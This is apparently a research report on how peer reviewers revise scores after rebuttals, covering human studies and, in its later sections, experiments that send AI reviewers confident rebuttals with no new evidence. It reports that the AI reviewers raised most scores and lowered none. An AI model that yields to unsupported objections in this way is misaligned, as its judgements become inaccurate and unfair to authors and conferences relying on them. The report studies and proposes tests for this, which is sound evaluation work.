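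Rebuttals can still matter when the initial review predicts the score change. A complaint about a missing baseline makes a rise predictable because authors can often supply the baseline. If our author sends the 74 and the 81 and the reviewer moves to a 6, her numbers caused the change, even though the first review made it likely. A high AUC for the initial review means that we can largely tell from it which reviewers can be persuaded, but it gives little evidence of what persuades them.

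Louis and colleagues had one language model list 44 features of the exchanges and a second model, which did not know the outcomes, check them. The link to score changes held up for 23 of the features when they switched models and tested a different year. Most of these 23 were ways for a reply to go wrong, which they call rebuttal failure modes, so it is easier to recognise a rebuttal that will fail than to name a technique that reliably works.

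Kargaran and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in rebuttals, and found that vague, generic defences and evasive answers were associated with unchanged scores. Gao, Eger and colleagues had earlier rated authors' responses to about 300 criticisms in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019). In the weak responses, authors loosely promised to try something in the final version, answered a point the reviewer had not raised, or apologised that the deadline had been close. Most weak responses politely conceded the fault without explaining how the author would fix it. In the strong ones, authors cited line numbers and results, and often disagreed with the reviewer while explaining why a request was hard to meet or beyond the paper's scope.

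In Kargaran and colleagues' analysis, reviewers tended to raise their scores after replies backed by evidence, but also after replies that merely agreed or disagreed without offering support. Some reviewers may yield to plain contradiction, or authors may simply say "we agree" to small complaints that were easy to settle. The two best predictors were the reviewer's own initial score and the average of the other reviewers' scores.

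### A trial of anchoring with no author in it

None of these records can show that reviewers move too little, because nobody knows how far they should have moved. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial designed to test whether they do. Some participants saw a flawed version of a paper and then the corrected one, while others saw only the corrected version. If reviewers don't anchor on their first scores, both groups should finish with the same scores.

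The 108 participants came from nine American research universities. All had a PhD or were studying for one, and had recently published in a field related to computer science. Each spent half an hour on a video call reviewing the same fake paper, which described a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites. The paper's main result appeared in an animated figure. The 54 people in the control group saw the full animation, in which the outcome measure improved from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other 54 saw only a frozen first frame, in which it improved from 2.21 to 2.23.

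Liu and colleagues told all participants that the study was about new kinds of media in papers, and the review form asked for comments on animated figures. People who had seen the frozen frame answered "N/A". The experimenter pretended to be puzzled, secretly switched the web page to the working animation, and asked them to reload it and revise their reviews. No participant worked out the study's real purpose.

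The experimenter blamed a technical error because reviewers who learned that the authors had corrected their own mistake might have withheld a point for carelessness, which would look like anchoring. Reviewers could not reasonably blame the authors for a frozen web page. The same correction also worked for every participant, whatever they had criticised.

| | Frozen figure | Same people after the correction | Control group |
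|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overall score (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Mean score for evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues measured the difference between groups as the chance that a randomly chosen member of the control group gave a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other group, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Before the correction, the value was 0.59 for the overall score (p = 0.058) and 0.64 for the evaluation score, which covers how well the paper's evidence supports its conclusions (p = 0.0096). The frozen figure had therefore clearly lowered the evaluation score and probably the overall score. After the correction, the values were 0.50 and 0.49, neither significantly different from 0.5 (p = 0.61 for both), so the trial found no significant anchoring.

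Only 15 of the 54 participants who saw the correction (28%) changed their overall score, nine by one point and six by two, while 22 changed the evaluation score. Yet the group's average ended close to the control group's. Judging by the control group, the better result raised the overall score by only about half a point on average, so most people had little reason to change theirs. At a conference, where there is no control group, an observer might well have called the 72% who kept their score after seeing a much better result stubborn.

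#### What the null result can rule out

A trial of this size can miss a good deal of anchoring. After the correction, the 95% confidence interval for the overall score is 0.40 to 0.61, which still includes the 0.59 measured before it. The interval for the evaluation score is 0.38 to 0.59, which excludes the original 0.64 but still allows for a difference about two-thirds as large as the original one.

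Participants who saw the correction raised their overall scores by 0.39 points on average. Comparison with the control group suggests that they should have raised them by 0.52, but the variances that Liu and colleagues published give that figure a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 1.1. The reviewers made only about a third of the right adjustment if it was 1.1 points, but adjusted slightly too much if it was 0.3.

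Liu and colleagues had aimed for a sample that could detect a remaining gap of 0.25 points, but scores varied more than they had expected. With the variances they observed, a one-sided comparison of means has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 0.7 points, which is larger than the initial 0.52-point gap caused by the frozen figure. A trial would need a little over 400 people in each group to detect the gap that would remain if reviewers closed only half of the initial one.

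One exploratory result is weak evidence that anchoring might affect less confident reviewers. Among the 13 participants in each group who were less than fairly confident in their reviews, the average score was 5.62 for those who saw the correction and 6.15 for those who saw the full animation from the start. Among the 41 in each group who were at least fairly confident, both averages were 6.00. With so few less confident participants, the difference between their averages could easily be chance.

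#### What the technical fault leaves out

Blaming the web page also left the author out of the experiment. Nobody thanked the reviewers, disputed their judgement, explained why 2.63 was impressive or asked for a higher score, and no other reviewer or area chair was watching. The trial therefore tests how people respond to new evidence alone. It cannot show whether an author's advocacy would have moved them further than the evidence justified or made them defend their first score. Those questions need experiments on persuasion and on the influence of other reviewers' opinions.

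The setting also differed from a conference in that an experimenter on a video call asked each person to look at the new figure and revise the review, so nobody could overlook the correction. The trial did not test reviewers who never open the rebuttal.

An evaluator could adapt this design to an AI judge by adding an arm to the rebuttal test in which the paper contains the strong result from the start. If the judge scores that version higher than it scores the original paper after reading the same result in a rebuttal, it is anchoring, unless it has some reason to distrust late results. One judge's scores should vary less than those of 108 people from different fields, so the evaluator should be able to detect smaller gaps.

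### Older counts, and why they differ

Earlier studies found that rebuttals had less effect. In reviews for the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Gao and colleagues counted 245 scores that rose, 248 that fell and 3,377 that didn't change. The mean stayed at 3.17 on a six-point scale. The best predictor of a change was the gap between a reviewer's score and those of the other reviewers. Adding features of the author's response improved predictions only slightly, though somewhat more for borderline papers.

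About a fifth of the papers at the same conference had no rebuttal, which gives a rough baseline for how often human reviewers change their scores without one. *Rebutting Rebuttals*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM based on the ACL 2018 scores, reports that reviewers changed 8% of the scores on those papers, compared with 13% across the conference. It concludes that about half of all changes had causes other than the rebuttal, such as rereading the paper, seeing the other reviews or hearing from the chairs. The comparison is imperfect, because the papers without rebuttals had much lower scores and more of their changes were downward. The article also estimates that fewer than 1% of the rebuttals turned a rejection into an acceptance.

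Authors did slightly better at CHI 2020, a conference on how people use computers. According to the conference's *The effect of rebuttals*, the mean score of the 2,275 papers with rebuttals rose from 2.63 to 2.79, and the average score did not change for 41% of them.

| Conference | Reviews | Scores changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 12,154 | 10% | not reported | not reported |
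| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 19% | 17% | 1% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 25% | 23% | 1% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3,006 | 30% | not reported | not reported |

The NeurIPS count comes from Liu and colleagues' review of earlier work. The conferences differ too much for the table to show that reviewers have steadily become more open-minded. EMNLP lets reviewers change a score by half a point, and Lu found that four-fifths of the changes there were that size. About two-thirds of those half-point changes moved a score from one recommendation to another. ICLR gives authors weeks to discuss their papers in public and lets them add results, which may help explain why scores there mostly rose while those at ACL 2018 went up and down equally often. ICLR used the same scale in both years, but the share of reviewers who posted in the discussion rose from 40% to 51%.

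### Stubbornness, weak rebuttals or inattention

That last figure suggests that inattention may explain much of the low movement. In roughly a third of the cases where an ICLR 2025 score stayed the same, the author had not replied, so the reviewer had no rebuttal to consider. In at least another quarter, the author replied but the reviewer posted nothing. The reviewer joined the discussion and kept the score in only 39% of cases. Some silent reviewers may have read the reply and found it unconvincing, so these figures don't establish a minimum rate of inattention.

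Weak rebuttals probably account for a large part of the rest. Many replies are vague or evasive, and even a good one may fix only one of a paper's several faults. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study saw a real improvement, but most still had little reason to change their overall score. The share due to weak rebuttals is unknown because nobody has rated the strength of a large set of them independently of how reviewers responded and then checked whether scores moved by the right amount.

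Stubbornness is the explanation for small score changes with the least evidence. The only trial that tested directly for anchoring found none, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and its reviewers did not argue with an author, which might provoke anchoring. Small changes alone are therefore weak evidence that human reviewers cling to their first scores.

For the same reason, 23% is too low a benchmark for an AI judge that reads every rebuttal. ICLR 2025 reviewers raised about 30% of scores when the author had replied, but some of them may never have read the reply. Reviewers who posted in the discussion raised about 40%, which is probably too high because some posted only to announce that they had raised the score. The rate for attentive human reviewers at that conference is most likely between 30% and 40%. An AI judge that raises 35% of its scores would do so about as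 often as they do, but it could still be raising the wrong ones.

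## Separating argument from advocacy in human evaluators

Human reviewers are a good standard for an AI judge only if their revisions depend on the quality of the argument rather than on who makes it, how often it is repeated, or how many others agree. Very few studies have tested this on reviewers reading rebuttals. The most carefully controlled experiments come from social psychology and mostly used students as subjects.

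### Good and bad arguments for an unwelcome exam

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) recruited 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri, supposedly to rate the broadcast quality of recordings. Each student heard one recording proposing that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The same man read every version.

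The strong version of the message supported comprehensive exams with statistics and other data, including a claim that the exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions, quotations and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions were the same length and made eight arguments. This improved on Chaiken's (1980) experiment, which had varied the number of arguments, because listeners can count arguments without weighing them.

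Petty and colleagues also varied the source and the stakes. Half the students were told that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and the rest that a class at a local high school had prepared it. Half were told that the exam might begin the following year, when they would have to take it, and the rest that it might begin in ten years. The table gives each group's average agreement on a standardised scale. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

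| When the exam might begin | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam could affect the students, strong arguments raised average agreement by 1.1 points over weak ones, and the expert source raised it by 0.1. When the exam could not affect them, argument strength made a difference of 0.3 points and the source made a difference of 0.7. Each group had about 18 students, so these estimates are rough, and the source's larger effect when the stakes were low was barely statistically significant.

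Good arguments also made the author seem more qualified. Students who heard the strong version rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, against 4.9 for the weak version. Better credentials raised that rating only from 5.7 to 6.8. A reviewer who says that an author seemed competent may therefore be responding to the argument.

Petty and Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model from results like these. According to the model, people who are willing and able to think about a message judge its arguments, which is the "central route" to persuasion. Others rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise, which is the "peripheral route". The two routes are ends of a continuum, and most people fall between them. In the invented dispute over mislabelled pictures, a reviewer on the central route would ask how the author obtained the 81% and the 74%, while one on the peripheral route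 might notice only that she sounded confident.

Real reviewers are hard to place. They have the expertise, but the paper's fate doesn't affect them the way a compulsory exam affects a student. Johnson and Eagly, reviewing this research, point out that its traditions define involvement differently. A reviewer may care most about looking competent to the area chair, or about having been right the first time, and the exam experiment varied neither.

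### What makes an argument strong

Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments by trying them out on other students. They classed an argument as strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it prompted mostly objections. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes the theory's main prediction true by definition. If a "strong" argument failed to persuade attentive people, researchers would conclude that it had not been strong.

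*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) tested whether the strong arguments were better than the weak ones by a standard that didn't depend on whether they persuaded anyone. Two judges checked 18 of the arguments against a fixed list of questions, such as whether a claimed benefit had other plausible explanations. About 90% of the answers were favourable for the strong arguments and 71% for the weak ones.

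The strong arguments for the exam were better than the weak ones in two ways. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) distinguishes how likely the exam was to produce a benefit from how desirable that benefit was. Higher starting salaries are more attractive than more parental support, whatever the evidence for either. The study's participants noticed only the difference in desirability.

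The 2002 study then varied only the support for the benefits. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read about a proposed oral exam. In both versions, grades had risen by 34% at a university that used the exam. The weak version added that this university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, an obvious alternative explanation for the rise. The students' attitudes to the exam didn't differ between versions, even among those who expected to take it. Of the 302 thoughts they wrote down, only two mentioned any of the weaknesses.

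With 15 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, roughly one standard deviation, among the more involved students. The list of thoughts is more worrying, because spotting alternative explanations is a large part of a reviewer's job. Researchers have practice at this that students lack, so they would probably do better, but it isn't safe to assume they always do. In a rebuttal test for an AI judge, the evaluator should define a reply's strength by features of its evidence, such as five runs versus one, not by how many people it persuades.

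#### How well the findings replicate

The largest replications concern a closely related 1983 study of whether argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated it with 2,365 participants in *Many Labs 3*. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, participants found the strong arguments more compelling, but this preference didn't reliably depend on need for cognition. The published statistics imply that ratings of the strong and weak arguments differed by about 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the strong arguments would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the weak ones about 60% of the time.

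Luttrell, Petty and Xu then revised the procedure and found the missing pattern. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports that nine other sites, with 1,219 participants in total, also found it using the revised procedure, though the effect was much smaller.

Other evidence is more favourable to the theory. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a 1983 experiment with magazine advertisements that found the same pattern as the exam study, with a celebrity endorser in place of the expert commission. It also cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects that broadly supports the theory. But *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, calls test results on personal stakes "somewhat unstable". It seems safe to conclude that people on average prefer better arguments, but the claim that attention greatly strengthens this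 preference is less certain than the 1981 figures suggest.

### Hearing the same thing again

Under Section 2's standard, a good judge revises an assessment almost no further in response to repetition. People don't meet this standard, although their response depends on what the author repeats and how closely they are paying attention.

In 1979, Cacioppo and Petty played students a persuasive message one, three or five times. Agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell. *Repeated Messages*, a summary of the experiments, explains that a few repetitions gave listeners time to appreciate the arguments, while further repetitions bored or annoyed them, which led them to think of objections. The number of arguments they could remember was almost unrelated to how much they changed their minds.

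Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009), in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, studied repetition together with argument quality. They showed 39 students arguments for a comprehensive exam, each for six seconds, then asked the students how much they agreed with those arguments and with some new ones. Some students believed the exam was coming to their own university, and others believed it was coming to a distant one.

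Students with nothing at stake rated new arguments at 3.78 out of 7 on average and repeated ones at 4.57. The increase was similar for weak and strong arguments. Among students with something at stake, repetition raised agreement with strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17, but agreement with weak arguments stayed about the same (3.34 for new ones and 3.20 for repeated ones). The results were similar in a second experiment with 52 students.

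The attentive students may have had a good reason to agree more the second time, because six seconds is not long and a second reading can reveal merits they missed in the first. The inattentive students had no such reason to agree more with weak arguments, since a second reading should have exposed the faults. Similarly, Claypool and colleagues (2004) found that repetition made people examine a message more closely when the topic mattered to them and less closely when it didn't. A reminder may therefore help an author who has a strong case and a careful reviewer, while repeating a weak case helps mainly when nobody is reading closely.

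Repetition can also distort people's sense of how many others agree. *Inferring the popularity of an opinion from its familiarity* (Weaver and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments in which people took an opinion to be widespread because one member of a group kept expressing it, even when they knew that every statement came from the same person. Science Update's interview with Weaver, *Opinion Repetition* (2007), summarizes the work as showing that one person's repetition is almost as influential as hearing the opinion from several people. The participants were judging how popular an opinion was, not whether it was right. Still, an area chair who reads the same reviewer's complaint in the review, the discussion and the final comments might think that several reviewers share it.

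### Giving advice too little weight

Research on advice finds the opposite error. In a typical experiment, people estimate some quantity, see another person's estimate and then revise their own. The weight they give the advice is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A reviewer who gives a paper a 5, learns that a colleague gave it an 8, and moves to 5.9 has given the colleague's view a weight of 0.3. If the two are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 0.5, which would give 6.5. People usually give others' views too little weight, which Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* describes this as the most consistent finding in the field.

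The shortfall grows with the number of advisers. Two equally good advisers should together receive 67% of the weight, and eight should receive 89%. But Yaniv and colleagues (2012) report that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. Someone who always gave them 40% would be 27 percentage points short with two advisers and 49 points short with eight.

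One explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for anyone else's. If so, reviewers should discount a rebuttal less than a bare number, because the author can give her reasons. But the author also wants a higher score, so a reviewer has good reason to give her opinion less weight than a neutral colleague's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues more generally that people would do better in these experiments if they took more advice, but that trusting others too readily can harm them outside the laboratory.

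*Advice taking vs combining opinions* (2024) found that people discounted the same information much less when the researchers called it advice than when they called it an opinion, apparently because advice seemed more helpful and therefore more trustworthy. An AI judge may be just as sensitive to whether the prompt calls a message a rebuttal, an objection or a correction.

### Reviewers who learn that others disagree

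In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested how other reviewers' opinions influence scientists. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to review 47 short research proposals and give each an overall score from 1 to 8. Most reviewers then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had invented each range to fall entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score. A control group saw only their own scores again and could change them.

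After seeing invented scores, reviewers changed 47.1% of their own, usually by one point and almost always towards the invented score. In the control group, they changed none of 30 scores. The control group's rate is the human counterpart of an AI judge's noise floor, although with so few reviews the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

The 47% is not a rate of human sycophancy, because some of those revisions could be warranted. The scores were fake, but the reviewers had good reason to believe that several colleagues had independently reached a different view, which would be evidence about a proposal's quality. Teplitskiy said in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* that it is generally good to take other experts' opinions into account. By the standards of advice research, leaving the other 53% unchanged may have been the bigger mistake.

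Reviewers also changed their scores unevenly, which is harder to defend. They lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time, and a large gap remained after the researchers controlled for confidence, expertise and seniority. An author appealing a very low score is therefore asking for the change these reviewers were least willing to make. Perhaps reviewers find it easier to admit that they missed a flaw than that they were too harsh. In the middle of the scale, they were about equally willing to move up or down.

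Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than the rest. Women's initial scores were as close as men's to the average of the other real reviewers' scores, and women were no less confident in them. The reviewers received no arguments, so these gaps can't reflect differences in how well people judge arguments.

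#### Who speaks first

Reviewers who change their scores to match their colleagues might also follow whoever speaks first. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested this at ICML 2020. After reading the rebuttals, reviewers there discussed papers with one another and the area chair, but authors couldn't take part.

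The researchers chose 1,544 papers on which reviewers disagreed and which seemed likely to be borderline. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the most negative reviewer to open it for the other half. They later invited the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join, so that both groups of papers would have similar participants. The requests affected who went first, as intended. When a reviewer opened the discussion, their initial score on a six-point scale averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

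ICML accepted 21% of the papers with positive openers and 25% of the others, whereas the first group should have done better if reviewers followed the first speaker. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher, so a positive opener could have raised acceptance only slightly, if at all. Mean scores rose by 0.01 in both groups. This null result is much more informative than the one from the small anchoring trial.

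The two studies are compatible. Teplitskiy and colleagues gave reviewers new information by telling them that other people disagreed. At ICML, reviewers could already read one another's reviews before the discussion, so the trial changed only the order in which they spoke. Older experiments had found that the first proposal in a group discussion has extra influence, but in some of them the first speakers had volunteered and may simply have been more assertive. A reviewer who dominates the whole discussion could still influence the others.

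#### Whether discussion makes panels more accurate

Reviewers can agree after a discussion without having found the right answer. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs. If it had been leading the pairs to the right answer, agreement between them should have increased too. Scores at ICLR also converged, possibly without becoming more accurate.

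Evidence on how discussion affects grant panels is limited, partly because they deliberate in private. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied proposal reviewers, but they worked alone and never exchanged reasons. The study cites earlier work showing that agreement between grant reviewers is only slightly better than chance, so discussion could either correct mistakes or produce an arbitrary consensus. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed randomized experiments at journals, conferences and funding agencies and concluded that little research has examined cause and effect in scientific evaluation.

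### Appeals against decisions and grades

Appeals, such as a researcher contesting a journal's rejection or a student contesting a grade, are the closest human equivalent to an author who keeps objecting after the verdict. There is little direct evidence on how people decide whether an appeal has merit. There appears to be no experiment in which editors or examiners received appeals that were equally forceful but differed in the quality of their arguments.

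Success rates don't show why appeals succeed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and the person who hears the appeal may not be the one who made the original decision. A high success rate could therefore mean that appellants choose their cases well, that the first decisions were poor or that examiners give in to avoid trouble. A university could learn more by running a version of the rebuttal test in which examiners re-mark old scripts after a well-founded appeal, an unfounded one or none at all.

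## Testing an AI reviewer with a rebuttal that contains no evidence

Researchers have tested AI reviewers by answering their reviews with confident rebuttals that contained no evidence, and the scores went up. Some scores change even without a rebuttal, so how much of the rise the rebuttals caused depends on the size of that variation.

### How often an AI reviewer repeats its own score

In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Zongrui Yang and a team at the University of Auckland measured how consistently AI reviewers score the same paper. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that Yang's team had each model review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for about a third.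 The differences were mostly small, with all ten scores falling within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

A rebuttal test compares only two scores, one before the reply and one after, so requiring all ten scores to match is stricter than necessary. Suppose GPT-6 Sol gave only two different scores to each of the 43.5% of papers whose ten scores did not all match. Two randomly chosen runs would then disagree on about 9% of all papers if one run in ten differed from the rest, and on about 24% if the runs split five and five. Half of these disagreements would be increases, so asking again without a rebuttal would raise between about 4% and 12% of scores.

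Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI reviewers rate ICLR 2027 submissions twice. When asked only for a rating, on a six-level scale, the two steadiest reviewers changed theirs in 5% and 6% of cases. A coarse scale can make a judge look steadier than it is. In Guo's *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), twenty models rating papers from 1 to 4 gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. When Guo reran four of the models on about two dozen papers, between one and five papers crossed the line between weak rejection and weak acceptance.

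An AI judge can give consistent grades without being a good judge. One that rejected everything would have a noise floor of zero and would look immune to empty rebuttals. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, compared two AI judges over four runs. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade every time, against 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra never passed a submission on both of the first two sets of requirements, which made agreement on the later decisions automatic. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent on the individual requirements. Its overall grades varied more because a submission has to meet every requirement in a set, so one changed answer can reverse the grade. An evaluator should therefore measure the noise floor on the output the conference will use.

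Switching to a new version of a model can move scores much further than running the same version again. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% as acceptable and Claude Opus 5.5 rated 10%. Ninety-five papers moved down and none moved up. Weeks pass between first and final scores at a conference, and Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. If a new version took over during the discussion period, many scores might fall regardless of what the authors wrote. Both scores in a rebuttal test therefore need to come from the same version, and the evaluator has to measure the noise floor again for each new version.

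### Two models and a confident reply

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, ran the most direct test. They took 100 papers from ICLR 2025, 25 of them rejected and 25 from each grade of acceptance (poster, spotlight and oral). They removed anything that identified the authors, and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review each paper and score it from 0 to 10. They then answered each model's criticisms with an automatically generated rebuttal that was confident but offered no new evidence, and recorded the new score. The third reply in the invented dispute about mislabelled pictures, in which the author insists that her evaluation is already comprehensive, is a rebuttal of this kind.

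Gemini 2.5 raised its scores by an average of 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.48), and GPT 5.1 raised its scores by an average of 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71). Neither model lowered any score.

The paper's main text reports that 81% of papers received a higher score, while a figure caption gives the share as 89% of cases across both models. The two figures could both be right. If 81 papers gained from both models and another 16 from only one, scores would have risen in 178 of 200 cases, or 89%. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so "at least four-fifths" is the safest summary.

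Scores rose about as much for rejected papers as for orals. If every author sent an empty rebuttal and every score rose by half a point, a conference that accepts a fixed share of papers would accept the same ones as before. If only some authors sent one, those who didn't reply or who conceded a fair criticism would lose out there. A conference with a fixed passing score would accept more papers.

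### What the probe leaves out

Wang and colleagues compared each new score only with the first one. They did not have the model score the paper again without a rebuttal, so they could not subtract the change expected from random variation. Random variation alone can't explain their result, though, because at least four-fifths of the scores rose and none fell. An independent second run is as likely to score lower than the first as higher, so chance can raise at most half of the scores and would lower about as many as it raised.

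A request to reconsider could still push scores in one direction, whatever the message says. Guo's study of why versions disagree happens to provide a rough test of this. He removed the scores and recommendations from reviews, then gave each review and its paper back to the model that had written the review and asked for a rating. Claude Opus 4.6 had originally rated 82% of 22 papers as acceptable, but rated only 64% as acceptable the second time. GPT-6 Sol's share rose from 29% to 38% of 24 papers, a difference of about two papers. Rating a paper again can therefore move the average score even without a rebuttal, in a direction that may depend on the model.

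Scoring the papers a second time with nothing changed would have corrected for this. Leysen and colleagues included such a control when they tested whether a statement about the authors' use of AI changed a paper's rating. They reviewed each paper twice with the same statement, and in their simulated conference some of the accepted papers were rejected on the second review. They counted only rejections beyond that level as an effect of the statement. The effect was between 8 and 18 percentage points for the reviewers with a statistically significant penalty.

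Wang and colleagues also didn't test a rebuttal that contained evidence, so it's hard to say how serious a half-point rise is. If a good new experiment would have raised the same scores by two points, the models do respond to evidence and only raise scores a little too much when someone objects. If the experiment would also have raised them by half a point, the models are responding to the presence of a reply, regardless of its content.

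#### Were the original criticisms right?

Some of the rises could have been warranted, if the reply led a model to reread the paper and drop a mistaken criticism. Guo had GPT-6.1 Sol check the weaknesses listed in reviews of 30 papers against the papers themselves. It found that the text contradicted 8% of the weaknesses raised by Claude Opus 4.6 and 5% of those raised by Claude Opus 5.5. The two models typically listed 12 and 27 weaknesses per paper, respectively, so each review would contain about one criticism that the paper contradicts. If reviews by Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 were similar, rereading the paper could have justified a small rise in many cases.

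No scores fell, which counts against this explanation. Rereading the papers should sometimes have revealed a missed fault or led the model to treat a criticism as more serious. If its first scores were right on average, rereading should have lowered scores about as much as it raised them. A rise of half a point with no falls means that either the first scores were generally too low or the second ones were too high. Wang and colleagues had no independent measure of the papers' quality on the models' scale, but the second possibility seems more likely because the reply contained nothing new.

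An evaluator can test whether an AI reviewer is correcting its mistakes or just yielding to disagreement by having an expert check its criticisms beforehand. The expert sorts them into those the paper supports and those it contradicts, and a rebuttal with no evidence then disputes one kind or the other. A good AI reviewer would withdraw the mistaken criticisms and keep the correct ones, while one that yields to any disagreement would withdraw both at similar rates.

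#### Would a less confident reply have worked as well?

The probe used one kind of message, so it can't show whether the models responded to the message's confidence or simply to the objection. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues rewrote the main claims in the same 100 papers in cautious, neutral and bold language, and compared the scores with those for the original text.

| Rewritten version | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
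|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers lower their scores for cautious language and barely respond to bold language. That fits Gemini 2.5, but GPT 5.1 lowered its scores nearly as much for bold language as for cautious language, and both drops were statistically significant. Neutral rewrites made no significant difference to either model's scores, so rewriting itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Bold wording didn't raise either model's average score, so it would be odd if the same models raised their scores because a rebuttal sounded bold. The objection itself may have affected the scores more than its tone did. But a claim in a paper and a reply to the reviewer are different enough that showing this would require testing a hedged rebuttal without evidence alongside the confident one.

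Later work on wording doesn't settle the question either. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested rewritten versions of 504 papers from the ICLR 2026 cycle, half of them accepted and half rejected. It also had each model review ten papers ten times to measure how much scores vary when the text stays the same. Guo cites it as finding that confident phrasing raises scores, which is not what Wang and colleagues found with bold language. In his own test, Guo deleted the passages admitting limitations or negative results from 21 papers and, for comparison, deleted background text of the same length. Without the admissions, the papers' estimated percentile rank fell by about one point with the GPT models and with Claude Opus 5.5, but neither change was statistically significant. Current models may therefore score papers lower for a hesitant tone but not for disclosing a weakness. If so, an author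 could safely concede a point in a rebuttal as long as she does it plainly, though nobody has shown this directly.

### Newer reviewers in panels

Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 are old models as of December 2026, so the half-point result may not apply to current ones. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) followed panels of up to eight newer AI reviewers, including Kimi K3, through review, rebuttal, discussion and the area chair's decision. The study used 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, and compared the panels with the recorded judgements of human reviewers at each stage.

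The AI reviewers' assessments shifted together, and the errors they shared at the start persisted. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and eight AI reviewers together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. These results don't show whether an empty rebuttal raises a score, but they do suggest that a conference can't rely on several AI reviewers to offset one that is too easily swayed. A rebuttal that sways one for a bad reason may well sway the others too, and averaging their scores would then leave most of the error in place. An evaluator should test the whole panel with empty rebuttals as well as its individual members.

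### How the numbers compare with human reviewers

Human reviewers at ICLR 2024 and 2025 raised about a fifth of their scores, by about 1.7 points each. Wang and colleagues' AI reviewers raised at least four-fifths of theirs, by about 0.65 points each, or 0.6 if the correct share is 89%. The two groups are much closer when averaged over all scores, with a rise of 0.28 or 0.37 points for the human reviewers, depending on the year, and 0.53 for the AI reviewers.

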